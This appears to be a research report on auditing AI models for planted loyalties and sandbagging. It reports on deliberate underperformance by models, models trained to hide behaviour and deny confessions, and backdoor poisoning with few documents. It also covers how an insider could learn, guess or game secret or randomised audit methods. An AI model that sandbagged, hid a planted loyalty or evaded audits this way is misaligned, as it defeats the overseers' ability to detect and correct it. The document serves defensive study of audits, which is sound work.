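The helper was a second AI model that tried each technique on up to 100 different inputs at once. Without it, the agent used the techniques too little or badly. The agent never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The tool meant to make models more honest did harm because the models often confessed to things they hadn't done, and the agent pursued these false leads. The agent also sometimes failed to use good evidence. When one model grew increasingly cheerful during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the behaviour outright, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

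White-box tools helped with some models and not others. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest of the four groups, but on models with the more effective training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone. The gains were larger in some individual cases. In one group, the agent noticed some models' subtle hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with conversation only, 8 with sparse autoencoders, and 14 with a tool that describes a model's activations in words. With the helper that wrote prefills, it noticed the hostility in 15.

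The behaviour most like a narrow loyalty, favouring Anthropic researchers, gave a similar result. The agent rarely noticed it through conversation, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs for one group of models and 14 of 16 for another. The implanters had trained these models to hide the behaviour when speaking as the assistant.

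Across all tools, average success was 51.3% for the easiest of the four groups of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than conversation alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Training a model not to confess thus made it harder to audit, even with tools that the training hadn't targeted. An audit that does well on one kind of test model may do poorly on another, and nobody knows which kind most resembles what a competent insider would build.

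Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models against questions and prefills, but not against the investigating agent or its white-box tools. The auditors, by contrast, developed their tools on 12 of the models, covering six behaviours that included the secret loyalty. Allowing ten guesses was also generous. Because every model had a hidden behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

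More recent work suggests that the quality of the test model can also affect the result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models' clinical answers and set an auditing agent to find them. For gender bias, one of the white-box tools revealed less about models that had kept more of their original conversational quality (correlation −0.40). For racial bias, models that were more accurate in their field revealed more (correlation 0.49). An audit's success on a clumsily altered model may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work on a carefully altered one, and it is hard to predict whether it would overstate or understate the audit's performance.

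### Implanters who prepared for the auditors

The UK AI Security Institute has run the exercise that comes closest to an adaptive test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. For comparison, it also had a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

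The red team knew roughly how the blue team would audit its models, and it could train them against black-box methods like those it expected. It could not train them against white-box detectors, a rule meant to represent a developer that keeps such methods out of training. But it could give the models harmless oddities that it thought might confuse those detectors. The blue team knew nothing about how the red team had made the models.

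The red and blue teams first played a trial game in which the red team made only a token effort. Two of the five models were sandbagging. The blue team had 40 hours and mostly succeeded with black-box methods, though it missed one of the two. The final game also had two sandbagging models among five. The blue team had 160 hours and could use white-box methods, yet it classified only one model correctly. It accused all three benign models and judged one of the sandbagging models to be the only one fit for release.

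The one correct answer was partly luck. The blue team's strongest suspicion about that model concerned a test on which it was performing honestly.

White-box methods might have done better if the blue team had trusted them. The team used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but they also raised false alarms about the harmless oddities, and the team had no good way to tell which alarms were real.

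In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It trained a model on one correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score jumped. This restored full performance in both sandbagging models but also raised the scores of some benign ones, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The blue team finished with two of the five models classified correctly. It caught the sandbagging model it had previously cleared and stopped suspecting a benign one, but it lost confidence in its earlier, correct judgment of the other sandbagging model. It had run out of time to try the method on the test that model was sandbagging, and later analysis suggested that doing so would have caught it.

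Auditors can bring out an ability that a sandbagging model is hiding by showing it a single correct answer. They have no obvious equivalent for a model with a planted loyalty, because it hides a preference, and questions about policy or products don't have correct answers to show it in the same way. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* also reports that the more promising detection methods need deeper access to a model than outside testers often get.

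The study can't supply a detection rate for planted loyalties because it used only ten models and one blue team, and it tested sandbagging rather than loyalty. The trial and final games also used different models, so the red team's effort may not explain the whole difference between them. But the blue team did worse when it had four times as many hours and more methods, the same pattern that adaptive testing produced for image classifiers. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* similarly found that models given instructions tailored to particular audit methods could lead both black-box and white-box audits to confident wrong answers.

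No team in the table reports running the auditors' actual tests on candidate models and revising the models until they passed, as an informed insider could.

| Study | What the implanter knew and did | Auditor's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | Worked at the same company as the auditor; no training to conceal | Automated conversations, the model's written reasoning, and two hours of human review | All five models classified correctly; the agent alone pointed to one of three saboteurs |
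| Lamerton and Roger, black-box audits | Designed both the models and the audits; kept the loyalty narrow, but describe no training against the audits | Fixed prompts and Petri, at five levels of knowledge | Fixed prompts: 0% at levels 1 to 3, at most 17% for any technique at level 4; Petri: false positives on untrained models at level 5 |
| Lamerton and Roger, data monitoring | Describe no attempt to disguise the planted data | 100 training conversations from each mixture | 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 top-rated conversations were planted |
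| Marks and colleagues | Trained the model to deny its motive | Varying access to the model; a sample of training data for three teams | The three teams with data succeeded; the team without it failed |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Trained the models not to confess to questions or prefills, but not against the full audit | Conversation plus one of twelve black-box or white-box tools | 35.5% success with conversation only, 58.0% with the best tool |
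| Taylor and colleagues, trial game | Made only a token effort to defeat the auditors | Black-box methods, 40 hours | Mostly successful; one of two sandbagging models missed |
| Taylor and colleagues, final game | Expected certain black-box methods and could train against them, but not against white-box detectors | Black-box and white-box methods for 160 hours, then training for 80 | One of five models right, then two of five |

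## Does keeping audit methods secret protect?

The rules of the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game barred the red team from using white-box detectors in training. A real developer would have to enforce such a rule on its own staff, including anyone who wants to break it. Keeping audit methods secret does protect, because someone planting a loyalty can't prepare a model for a test they don't know about. But that protection ends once the secret gets out, and a secret method is harder to check and improve than a published one.

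### What a secret buys

A held-out method, which the developer withholds from everyone who trains the model, only has to stay secret until that model is finished, whereas an army needs its cipher to hold for years. If the implanter learns the method a week later, the weights are already fixed, but the leak would still matter for the next version.

While the audit methods stay secret, the implanter can't practice against them, so their chance of passing stays the same as on a first attempt. They could instead try to build a model that would pass any test they can imagine, but that takes more work and may leave the loyalty too weak to be useful.

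Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares hidden defences to a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but the next one has heard about it and walks around. The defender can dig several pits, or keep replacing old pits with new ones, so that every attack is like a first attack. A hidden camera is different, because a trespasser can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

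The secrecy of an audit method depends partly on how auditors handle a failure. If they send the model back to its trainers with an explanation, the insider who planted the loyalty learns what to avoid. If they record the result privately and start an investigation, the insider may not find out which method caught the model.

There is some evidence that attackers use what defenders publish. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws disclosed in full with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure increased the risk of a first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more targets. But most of those attackers were presumably outsiders who relied on public reports, and an insider may not need them.

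### Who the secret slows down

Secrecy also hinders the people who would find a method's mistakes. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, gave a simple model of this trade-off in 2002. After $t$ hours of testing and repair, the probability that a large program fails its next security test is roughly

$$E \approx \frac{K}{t},$$

where $K$ depends on how good the program was to begin with. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw $\lambda$ times harder to find. Friendly testers will then have done only $1/\lambda$ as much useful work, which leaves more flaws, but attackers also need $\lambda$ times as long to find one. The two effects cancel, so in the ideal case open and closed systems are equally secure.

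The cancellation depends on secrecy slowing both sides equally. If it makes flaws $\lambda_r$ times harder to find for reviewers and $\lambda_i$ times harder for the implanter, the same reasoning gives

$$E \approx \frac{K}{t}\cdot\frac{\lambda_r}{\lambda_i}.$$

Suppose a secret audit method gets a tenth of the useful review that a published one would. If secrecy makes the implanter's search for flaws in the method a hundred times harder, the developer is ten times better off. If the implanter works near the audit team and secrecy makes the search only twice as hard, the developer is five times worse off. These figures indicate whether secrecy helps or hurts, but not by how much, because Anderson's model describes software with very many bugs that people find by random testing.

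In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) find instead that secrecy can favor attackers. In their game, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Honest hackers report what they find, while malicious ones exploit it and usually have more to gain. Closed systems are harder to examine, which deters honest hackers first. With enough hackers, malicious ones are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

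Something similar could happen to audits. Academics and hobbyists can take apart a public tool such as Petri, while only the audit team and people with a strong reason to beat a secret method will study it. But Park and Park assume that there are many outside searchers, and that at least some honest ones can examine open systems for free. A single insider facing a single audit doesn't fit those assumptions, so their theorem doesn't settle whether secrecy protects audits.

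Publishing audit methods has limits too. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker will find one of them in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand, with only a 0.1% chance that the attacker's is among them. Similarly, if there are very many unusual ways for a model with a planted loyalty to pass an audit, outside reviewers won't find them all.

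Secrecy also makes it easier to put off repairs. Anderson's team often found that companies kept quiet about bugs until publicity forced them to act. One company had nine months' warning before publication and spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame. If a secret audit method has a blind spot, only the people who built it know, and they may have promised their managers that it works.

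An accusation based on a secret method is also hard to defend. If a developer accuses an employee of planting a loyalty, both the employee and a court will want to see the evidence. The Volkswagen measurements were convincing partly because California's regulator could test the cars itself.

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article by Swire on when disclosure helps attackers more and when it helps defenders more. It tends to help attackers more where defenders can reliably identify one another and a chain of command can install better defences, as in an army. It tends to help defenders more where many third parties use a system and nobody can inform only the friendly ones. An AI company resembles the military case because it has a chain of command and knows who its staff are, but an informed insider is among the people it has identified as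 friendly.

### The leak at KPMG

A secret can leak even when an outside body holds it, as happened with the accounting firm KPMG. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, inspects some of each large firm's audits without telling the firm in advance which ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2019 that senior people at KPMG, which had done badly in earlier inspections, had obtained confidential inspection lists through former Board staff the firm had hired. KPMG then reviewed and revised files for the listed audits before the inspectors saw them.

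The scheme came to light in 2017 after someone inside KPMG reported it. The firm paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams, and had to hire an independent consultant. Prosecutors charged six people, five from KPMG and one from the regulator.

The inspectors' standards were public, and only the list of files they would open was secret. Each list covered one round of inspections, so KPMG needed a new leak for the next. More people had to take part each time, and any of them could report it. If the secret had been a method that the regulator used for years, one leak would have been enough.

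AI companies and outside evaluators hire from a small pool of specialists, so people who know a hidden method will sometimes move to a training team. A confidentiality agreement lets the developer sue them for a breach, but they will still know the method.

### Guessing the secret

An implanter may not need a leak to learn a secret audit method if it resembles published ones. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) argues that a key is easier to hide than the workings of a lock, even though a computer stores both as strings of bits, because an encrypted message only has to be secret, while a disguised program also has to run. Running it gives away information, and researchers have proved that some programs can't be disguised at all.

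He describes the copy protection on DVDs as security by obscurity. Every disc has to carry the key for the player to show the film, so the protection depends on buyers not knowing where to look. That obscurity "wears out" whenever someone reverse-engineers the system or the owner slips up. The encryption was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key within 18 seconds by trying every possibility. Researchers had published that weakness before the well-known program for copying DVDs appeared, but it seemed too obscure for everyday use.

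The closest test in machine learning comes from image classifiers. In 2017, Meng and Chen proposed MagNet, a defence that detected and cleaned up altered images using autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce ordinary images. To protect against an attacker who knew the method, they suggested training many autoencoders and picking among them at random, an idea they took from cryptography. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders, and images that fooled those nearly always fooled the defender's as well.

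Later defences scrambled each image with a secret key and trained the classifier on the scrambled images. One by AprilPyone and Kiya reportedly kept about 90% accuracy under attack. Rusu and colleagues (2022) defeated a defence of this type without the key by learning an approximation of the secret step. They also proposed a key-based defence that resisted the attacks they tried, but they didn't claim it would resist all attacks.

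These keys failed because the attacker didn't need them. The same could happen to an audit that hides only its details. A detector trained on private data may still detect much the same thing as a published detector, so an implanter who has prepared for the published one would have a head start. A held-out method gives more protection if it relies on a different kind of evidence, such as training data instead of conversations.

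### How a secret method wears out

An audit method loses its secrecy through use, even if nobody leaks or guesses it. Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem with a holdout set, a sample of data kept back to check a finished model. The first check is reliable, but if they keep adjusting the model based on the results, it gradually becomes fitted to the holdout set, and a good score no longer shows that it will work on new data.

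Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, measured how quickly this can happen. Their simplest argument carries over to audits. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a loyal model passes the hidden audit if its implanter has learned nothing about that audit. If everything the implanter has learned fits into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ different things they could have learned, and so at most $2^k$ models they could have built in response. The chance that the submitted model passes is therefore at most

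$$2^k\beta.$$

With $\beta$ = 10%, three bits raise the limit to 80%, and after four bits there is no guarantee at all.

This is an upper limit, and an implanter would have to use every result perfectly to reach it, but it shows why the amount of feedback matters. Suppose a much stricter audit has $\beta$ = 0.1%, and the implanter submits one model after another until one passes. If the auditors report only "fail", the implanter has only one possible next step each time, so ten attempts give at most a 1% chance of success. If the auditors also say which of eight tests the model failed, the implanter can respond in eight different ways each time. The limit is then about 58% after four attempts, and after five it no longer guarantees anything.

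Dwork and colleagues also designed a holdout set that people can safely reuse many times. An analyst asks whether a result found in the training data also holds in the holdout data. If it does, the algorithm, Thresholdout, confirms this and reveals nothing else. If it doesn't, the algorithm returns a figure with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) calls this quadratic limit a drawback and proposes an alternative.

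The equivalent of a failed check is a model that passes the known tests but fails the hidden one. Honest teams should rarely produce such models, so routine use of the hidden audit reveals little about it. An implanter searching for a way past the audit will produce them repeatedly, and each one reveals some of the secret but also warns the developer. A developer who sees such a result should ask why before anyone retrains the model.

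Coarser feedback makes honest mistakes harder to fix, because the people fixing them need to know what went wrong. Some feedback is also unavoidable. If the company delays a release, the implanter can guess that the model failed the audit. If the company releases the model, the implanter knows that the loyalty got through the audit and can use the same approach on the next model.

These guarantees assume that the hidden data are a random sample. But people choose audit methods, often from a short list of known ideas, so the implanter may start with a better chance than $\beta$.

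### How to hold a method out

The developer needs a separate team to build and run the method, with its own storage and computing accounts and managers who don't run model training. If someone moves from that team to training, the developer should replace whatever parts of the method they knew. The KPMG case suggests that moves from training to that team also need care, since former colleagues may ask for favours.

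An outside auditor could hold the method instead. In a debate over Swire's model, Aitel (2004) objected in *Security & Obscurity* that hiding a program's workings does little good, because an attacker can run it as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. An audit that exists only on an outside auditor's machines would meet those conditions. The auditor would then need the model's weights, or would have to run the method inside the developer's systems, where administrators might be able to copy it. The second arrangement seems more likely because developers are reluctant to share their weights outside the company, but it would keep the method less secret.

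Someone other than the method's creators should test it before anyone relies on it. A few reviewers could do this in confidence, using models, some loyal and some clean, that the training team didn't build. The auditors could also publish a hash of the method in advance. The hash would reveal nothing useful, but when the auditors retire and publish the method, anyone could check that it was the one they had used.

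A secret audit method should be used sparingly. The auditors might run it only on models that are about to be released, log every run, and report the details to a few people who had no part in training. They should decide in advance how many unexplained failures they will accept before retiring it. If they suspect a leak, they should immediately stop using it as a secret method, publish it, and add it to the routine audit, where it may still catch insiders who plant loyalties carelessly.

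An exposed audit method is hard to replace, because a new one may take months of research and may not work. There are few alternatives, and on the hardest models in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, no tool was much better than plain conversation. A developer who holds back one of the few useful tools can't use it during training, when it might reveal problems that nobody planted. Holding it back seems unwise unless the routine audit is good enough without it.

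In a January 2026 note, Forethought proposes first letting a red team attack a fixed set of known audit methods. Researchers would add measures such as hiding the methods from the red team only if the defenders kept losing, and would then have to show that each addition was necessary and helped.

### What developers disclose

Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have published a good deal about how they audit models. Both insiders who want to plant a loyalty and people trying to improve the methods can learn from this work.

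As of October 2026, no major developer appears to have published whether it keeps any loyalty audit method secret from its own training staff, how many times such a method has been used, or who could authorise access to it. Outside auditors don't appear to publish this about their own methods either. Forethought's note discusses hiding audit details as something companies should perhaps start doing, which suggests its author didn't know of an established practice.

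A company could answer most of these questions without revealing the method. It could disclose that a held-out method exists, who holds it, how often it has been used, when it was last replaced, and whether independent reviewers have tested it. Implanters would learn that a hidden test exists, which they should assume anyway, and the disclosure might deter some of them.

### Strong methods and weak ones

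Suppose a held-out method catches a loyal model with probability $s$ if the implanter doesn't know about it and $r$ if they do, and that it has leaked with probability $\ell$. The overall chance of catching the model is

$$(1-\ell)\,s+\ell\, r.$$

If $s$ is 80% and the chance of a leak is 30%, a strong method that still catches 60% of the models built to evade it has an expected catch rate of 74%. A weak method that catches only 5% of those models has an expected rate of about 58%. Publishing the methods would lower these rates to 60% and 5%, so secrecy adds 14 percentage points to the strong method and about 53 to the weak one.

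Secrecy therefore seems to help the weakest methods most, but that gain depends almost entirely on $\ell$, which the developer can't measure. Leaks are hard to notice, and an insider who has learned the method will keep quiet. The estimate of $s$ is also doubtful, because few people have looked for the method's mistakes. If the chance of a leak is really 90%, the strong method still catches 62% of loyal models, while the weak one catches less than 13%.

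A developer with a strong audit method loses little by hiding one version of it for a while, as long as competent people outside the audit team have tested it. A developer with a weak method may still want to hide it, because the implanter then has to find it, guess it or risk being caught. But that developer shouldn't tell its board or the public that the audit catches 80% of planted loyalties, because it can defend a figure of only 5% against an insider who may already know the method.

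## Does choosing audit methods at random protect?

A developer can publish all its audit methods, prompts and sampling rules, and how likely it is to use each, without letting an insider know which methods it will run on a particular model. It does this by choosing at random after the model is finished. Random choice protects the developer when its auditors can't run every method, but it adds no protection against a loyalty that every method would miss.

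Choosing audit methods at random respects Kerckhoffs's principle. The rule is public, and the key is the audit draw, the random choice of methods, prompts or samples for a particular audit. The draw is easy to replace because every audit gets a new one. It is also harder to steal than a cipher key, which correspondents have to agree on before they can use it. Auditors can wait to make the draw until the weights are fixed, so there is nothing to leak while the implanter is still training the model.

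### Announcing the odds

In the simplest inspection game, an inspector decides whether to inspect and an individual decides whether to obey the law, each without seeing the other's choice. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always inspects, the individual obeys and the inspections waste money. If the inspector then stops, the individual starts breaking the law. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, so some violations still happen.

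The inspector does better by announcing the odds in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an inspector who leaves each decision to a "roulette wheel" or another device whose odds anyone can verify. In one version, the inspector has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. By committing to essentially the same odds as before, the inspector can get the other side to obey with certainty for as long as any inspections remain. (An audit team with a budget for three thorough audits a year should therefore keep quiet about having used the third.)

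The announcement works by making the violation a bad bet. Suppose an implanter gains $G$ if a loyalty gets through and loses $L$ if the auditors catch it. If they catch it with overall probability $P$, planting it doesn't pay when

$$P \ge \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Someone who stands to lose four times what they could gain should give up once $P$ reaches 20%. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) compares audit probabilities to tolls on congested roads, since both influence people's choices by changing how attractive each option is.

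A developer could also raise $L$. *Audit Games* (2013) lets the defender set the punishment along with the inspections, but also counts the harm that punishment does to the defender. In its example, heavy fines at a hospital worsen the working atmosphere and reduce productivity. At an AI company, heavy penalties might discourage honest researchers from reporting a contaminated dataset. They would also do little to deter a state, which may lose almost nothing when the company catches its recruit and can recruit another.

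Stackelberg security games apply the same idea to guarding places. A defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a probability of covering each one. The attacker knows these probabilities when picking a target, but not where the guards are on a given day. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) lists several deployed systems, including dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro and US Coast Guard patrols in Boston harbour.

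For random choice to protect, attackers have to believe the announced odds. According to *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), the usual argument for why they would is that the defender chooses every day and so builds a reputation that attackers can observe. A company that releases a few models a year can't build a reputation that way, so it would need something like a random draw that its own staff can check.

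### Two methods and three implants

Here, an implant is a way of building a loyalty into a model. The table gives invented probabilities that an audit detects each of three implants.

| What the auditors run | Implant 1 | Implant 2 | Implant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Method B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| A or B, with equal probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Both, if independent | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

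Suppose for now that the implanter can build only implants 1 and 2. If the auditors always run method A, an implanter who knows this will build implant 2, which the auditors will catch with probability 0.2. If they always run method B, the implanter will build implant 1, which they will catch with probability only 0.1. So if the implanter knows in advance which single method the auditors will run, the auditors' chance of catching the implant is at most 0.2.

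If the auditors toss a coin, the probability of detection is 0.45 for either implant. The implanter can know the whole table and the odds and still has no better option. In the notation used earlier, where $d(w,a)$ is the probability that audit $a$ catches a loyal model with weights $w$, the auditors now get

$$\max_{p}\,\min_w\,\sum_a p_a\,d(w,a),$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of running audit $a$. This can't be worse than the best fixed choice, because always running one method is just a special case. It also can't be better than picking the right method after seeing the implant, which would give 0.7 here. Equal odds happen to be the best in this example. For other tables, a computer can find the best odds quickly.

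The gain from randomising depends on the draw staying secret until the implanter can no longer change the model. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) points out that if attackers see the draw before they act, a defender who randomises can do no better on average than one who makes the best fixed choice. In the example the defender does worse. If the implanter learns the result of the coin toss in time, the auditors' chance of detection is 0.2 half the time and 0.1 the other half, or 0.15 on average, compared with 0.2 for always running method A. If the implanter learns the result in time with probability $\ell$, the auditors' chance is $0.45-0.30\,\ell$, so tossing the coin beats always running method A unless $\ell$ is above about 83%.

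The developer may not know whether the implanter has considered the announced odds. Here it makes no difference, because the implanter gains exactly what the auditors lose, and equal odds are the auditors' safest choice either way. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) finds that in many games where the attacker strikes once, the defender's best announced odds are also right against an attacker who can't observe them. This is often untrue when the attacker can strike several times, as an insider might by planting more than one loyalty.

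Running both methods is better than choosing between them. If they detect implants independently, the implanter's best option is implant 2, which the auditors catch with probability $1-0.8\times0.3=0.76$. Even if the methods overlap as much as possible, the probability is still 0.7. Picking one method at random is therefore useful only when the developer can't run them all, which may well be the case because skilled people's time is often scarce. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the blue team spent 240 hours on the five models in the final round.

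With more methods, the benefit of choosing at random depends on how many of them a loyalty can evade. Suppose there are ten methods and the auditors have time for three. If a loyalty evades five of the ten and the other five would always catch it, a random choice of three catches it 92% of the time. That falls to 53% if it evades eight, and to 30% if it evades nine. If the auditors always used the same three methods, an insider who knew which ones would only have to evade those three. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) studies a similar limit, in which each inspector can check only some of the possible violations. Its motivation was privacy breaches by malicious insiders.

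Choosing between the methods at random does not help against implant 3. Each method catches it with probability 0.05, so a random choice does too, whatever the odds, and running both raises the probability only to about 0.10. An insider who can rehearse with both methods can keep looking for a similar implant, and the random draw does not hinder the search. If the insider has an even chance of finding one, the auditors' overall chance of detection falls from 45% to 25%.

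### Image defences that relied on chance

Researchers defending image classifiers tried randomness early and met the same difficulty. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger black frame, which gave 12,528 possible arrangements per image. The method needed no retraining and barely affected accuracy on ordinary images. Against attackers who didn't know about the method, one classifier kept about 97% accuracy under step-by-step attacks that reduced its accuracy to zero without the defense. Combined with adversarial training, the method came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where the same adversarially trained model without it came 56th.

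Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and the range of sizes but not the arrangement for a particular image. When these attackers prepared for one arrangement, or for a small fixed set of them, accuracy fell to 32.8% in the worst case. Athalye and colleagues then reduced accuracy to zero with an attacker who knew the distribution of the random choices but not the draw, and who averaged over many possible draws while altering the image. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered image fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

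Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network each time it processed an image, and its accuracy under attack also fell to zero. A third randomly cropped or rebuilt images, and the paper that proposed it had called the attacker's lack of access to the randomness "particularly crucial". The same kind of averaging helped to defeat it too.

In each case the draw was secret and there were often many possible draws, but they were too much alike. With a good cipher, an encrypted message that makes sense when decrypted with one key is gibberish with nearly all the others. With random resizing, one altered image could fool the model under nearly all 12,528 arrangements, so the arrangements were like thousands of audit methods with the same blind spot. An audit that draws from a thousand rewordings of the same question may be no better. Drawing from different kinds of evidence, such as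 training data, activations and conversations, gives the implanter more to prepare for.

Randomness can even help the attacker. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that defences against attackers with full access should avoid randomness where possible. If an altered image fools a randomised classifier one time in ten, an attacker who submits it 22 times has a 90% chance of success, whereas a classifier without randomness would give the same correct answer every time. The paper also reports that removing randomness made defences easier to evaluate and did not weaken those that were truly robust.

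Randomised audits are also hard to evaluate. If an audit catches a certain implant 45% of the time, one run gives little evidence of how good the audit is. Estimating the rate to within about ten percentage points takes nearly 100 runs.

### Randomness that still works when the attacker knows it

One randomised defence has a proof behind it. Randomised smoothing takes an ordinary classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, which returns whatever answer $f$ gives most often when someone adds random noise to the image:

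$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big],\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, which follows a normal distribution. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that the answer can't change as long as the attacker alters the image by less than

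$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius $R$ is about 0.64. The measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker could spend 0.64 on a single pixel value, or 0.0064 on each of 10,000.

Smoothing's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows $f$, $\sigma$ and the whole procedure. Random resizing depended on the attacker failing to find an image that worked under most draws. Smoothing defines its prediction by what happens across all draws, and the proof covers every change within the radius. In practice nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the defender estimates them from many noisy copies and accepts a small, known chance of error. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) notes that more noise makes the classifier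 more robust but less accurate on ordinary images.

The proof doesn't cover planted behaviour in general, because it shows only that the answer stays the same within the radius, not that the answer is right. An implanter who trains $f$ can make the answer wrong everywhere in a region, or use a trigger that changes the input by more than $R$. But a loyalty audit can similarly draw random samples, which lets the defender calculate the chance of detection without assuming that the implanter doesn't know the rule.

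### Sampling the training data

Suppose that a share $f$ of the training records is bad, and that a reviewer who examines a bad record recognises it with probability $s$. Each random check then finds a bad record with probability $sf$, and $n$ checks find at least one with probability

$$1-(1-sf)^n.$$

If a fraction $f=0.1\%$ of the records are bad and the reviewer recognises every bad record they check ($s=1$), checking $n=3{,}000$ records at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance takes about $3/(sf)$ checks, so a reviewer who recognises only 40% of the bad records needs about 7,500.

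The developer can publish $n$ and the sampling rule without weakening this result. An implanter gains nothing by choosing where to put the bad records, because every record is equally likely to be sampled. If the auditors always checked the same 3,000 records, an implanter who knew which records those were could keep the bad ones out, and the audit would never find them.

Randomness doesn't stop the implanter from reducing $f$ by using fewer records, or $s$ by using less suspicious ones. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If only 250 documents are bad, the auditors have to read about 1.2% of the collection for a 95% chance of reading at least one, which means 12 million documents out of a billion. An AI monitor could read that many, but if it wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary documents,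 it would raise 240,000 false alarms for about three real finds. A loyalty may need more examples than a backdoor, as the one Lamerton and Roger planted did, and that would make the auditors' job easier.

### Why random prompts usually miss

The same formula applies to conversations with the finished model. Here $f$ is the share of test conversations that meet the loyalty's activation condition, and $s$ is the probability that the model then acts on its loyalty and the auditor notices.

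The condition can be very rare if it has several parts. The loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's models needed both a user with extreme views and the right politician. Suppose one ordinary conversation in 1,000 involves a user with extreme political views, and one in 20 of those concerns the right politician. Then $f$ is one in 20,000. When both parts were present, these models acted on the loyalty about 70% of the time, so even auditors who noticed every instance would need about 86,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the condition is a long password, no feasible number of random conversations will meet it.

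Auditors can learn almost nothing from conversations that don't meet the condition. Lamerton and Roger trained their models to stay close to the original model on ordinary conversations, then compared each trained model's predictions with the original's on real users' conversations. The difference was below 0.006 per token (a word or part of a word) on a standard measure that is zero when two models' predictions are identical.

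Auditors are more likely to find a loyalty if they sample more heavily where it would matter, such as in conversations about plausible principals. When the models discussed the politician they were loyal to with a user who didn't meet the condition, they still showed the loyalty in 1.5 to 2.5% of cases. At those rates, an auditor who already suspected the right politician would need 120 to 200 such conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the loyalty at least once. This estimate is rough because it rests on three to five cases per model, and the AI judge that counted them sometimes reported a loyalty that wasn't there.

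Choosing at random which suspicions to investigate can also help. Suppose auditors have 25 suspected principals and ten possible activation conditions, which make 250 combinations, but can investigate only 50. If they always investigate the same 50, an insider who knows the list can build a loyalty outside it. If they choose 50 at random after the model is finished, they have a 20% chance of including the right combination, assuming it is among the 250. The investigation may still miss the loyalty, but the insider can no longer be sure that it won't be investigated.

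As noted earlier, a model may also recognise a test and behave itself, and drawing the prompts at random doesn't prevent that.

### What financial auditors do

Auditors of company accounts have long faced insiders who know the usual tests, since the same finance staff may deal with them year after year. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) requires auditors to include "an element of unpredictability" in the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. The stated reason is that people who know the normal procedures may be better placed to conceal fraud. Examples in the standard include unannounced visits, different sampling methods, and tests of accounts that would normally be too small to matter. The standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

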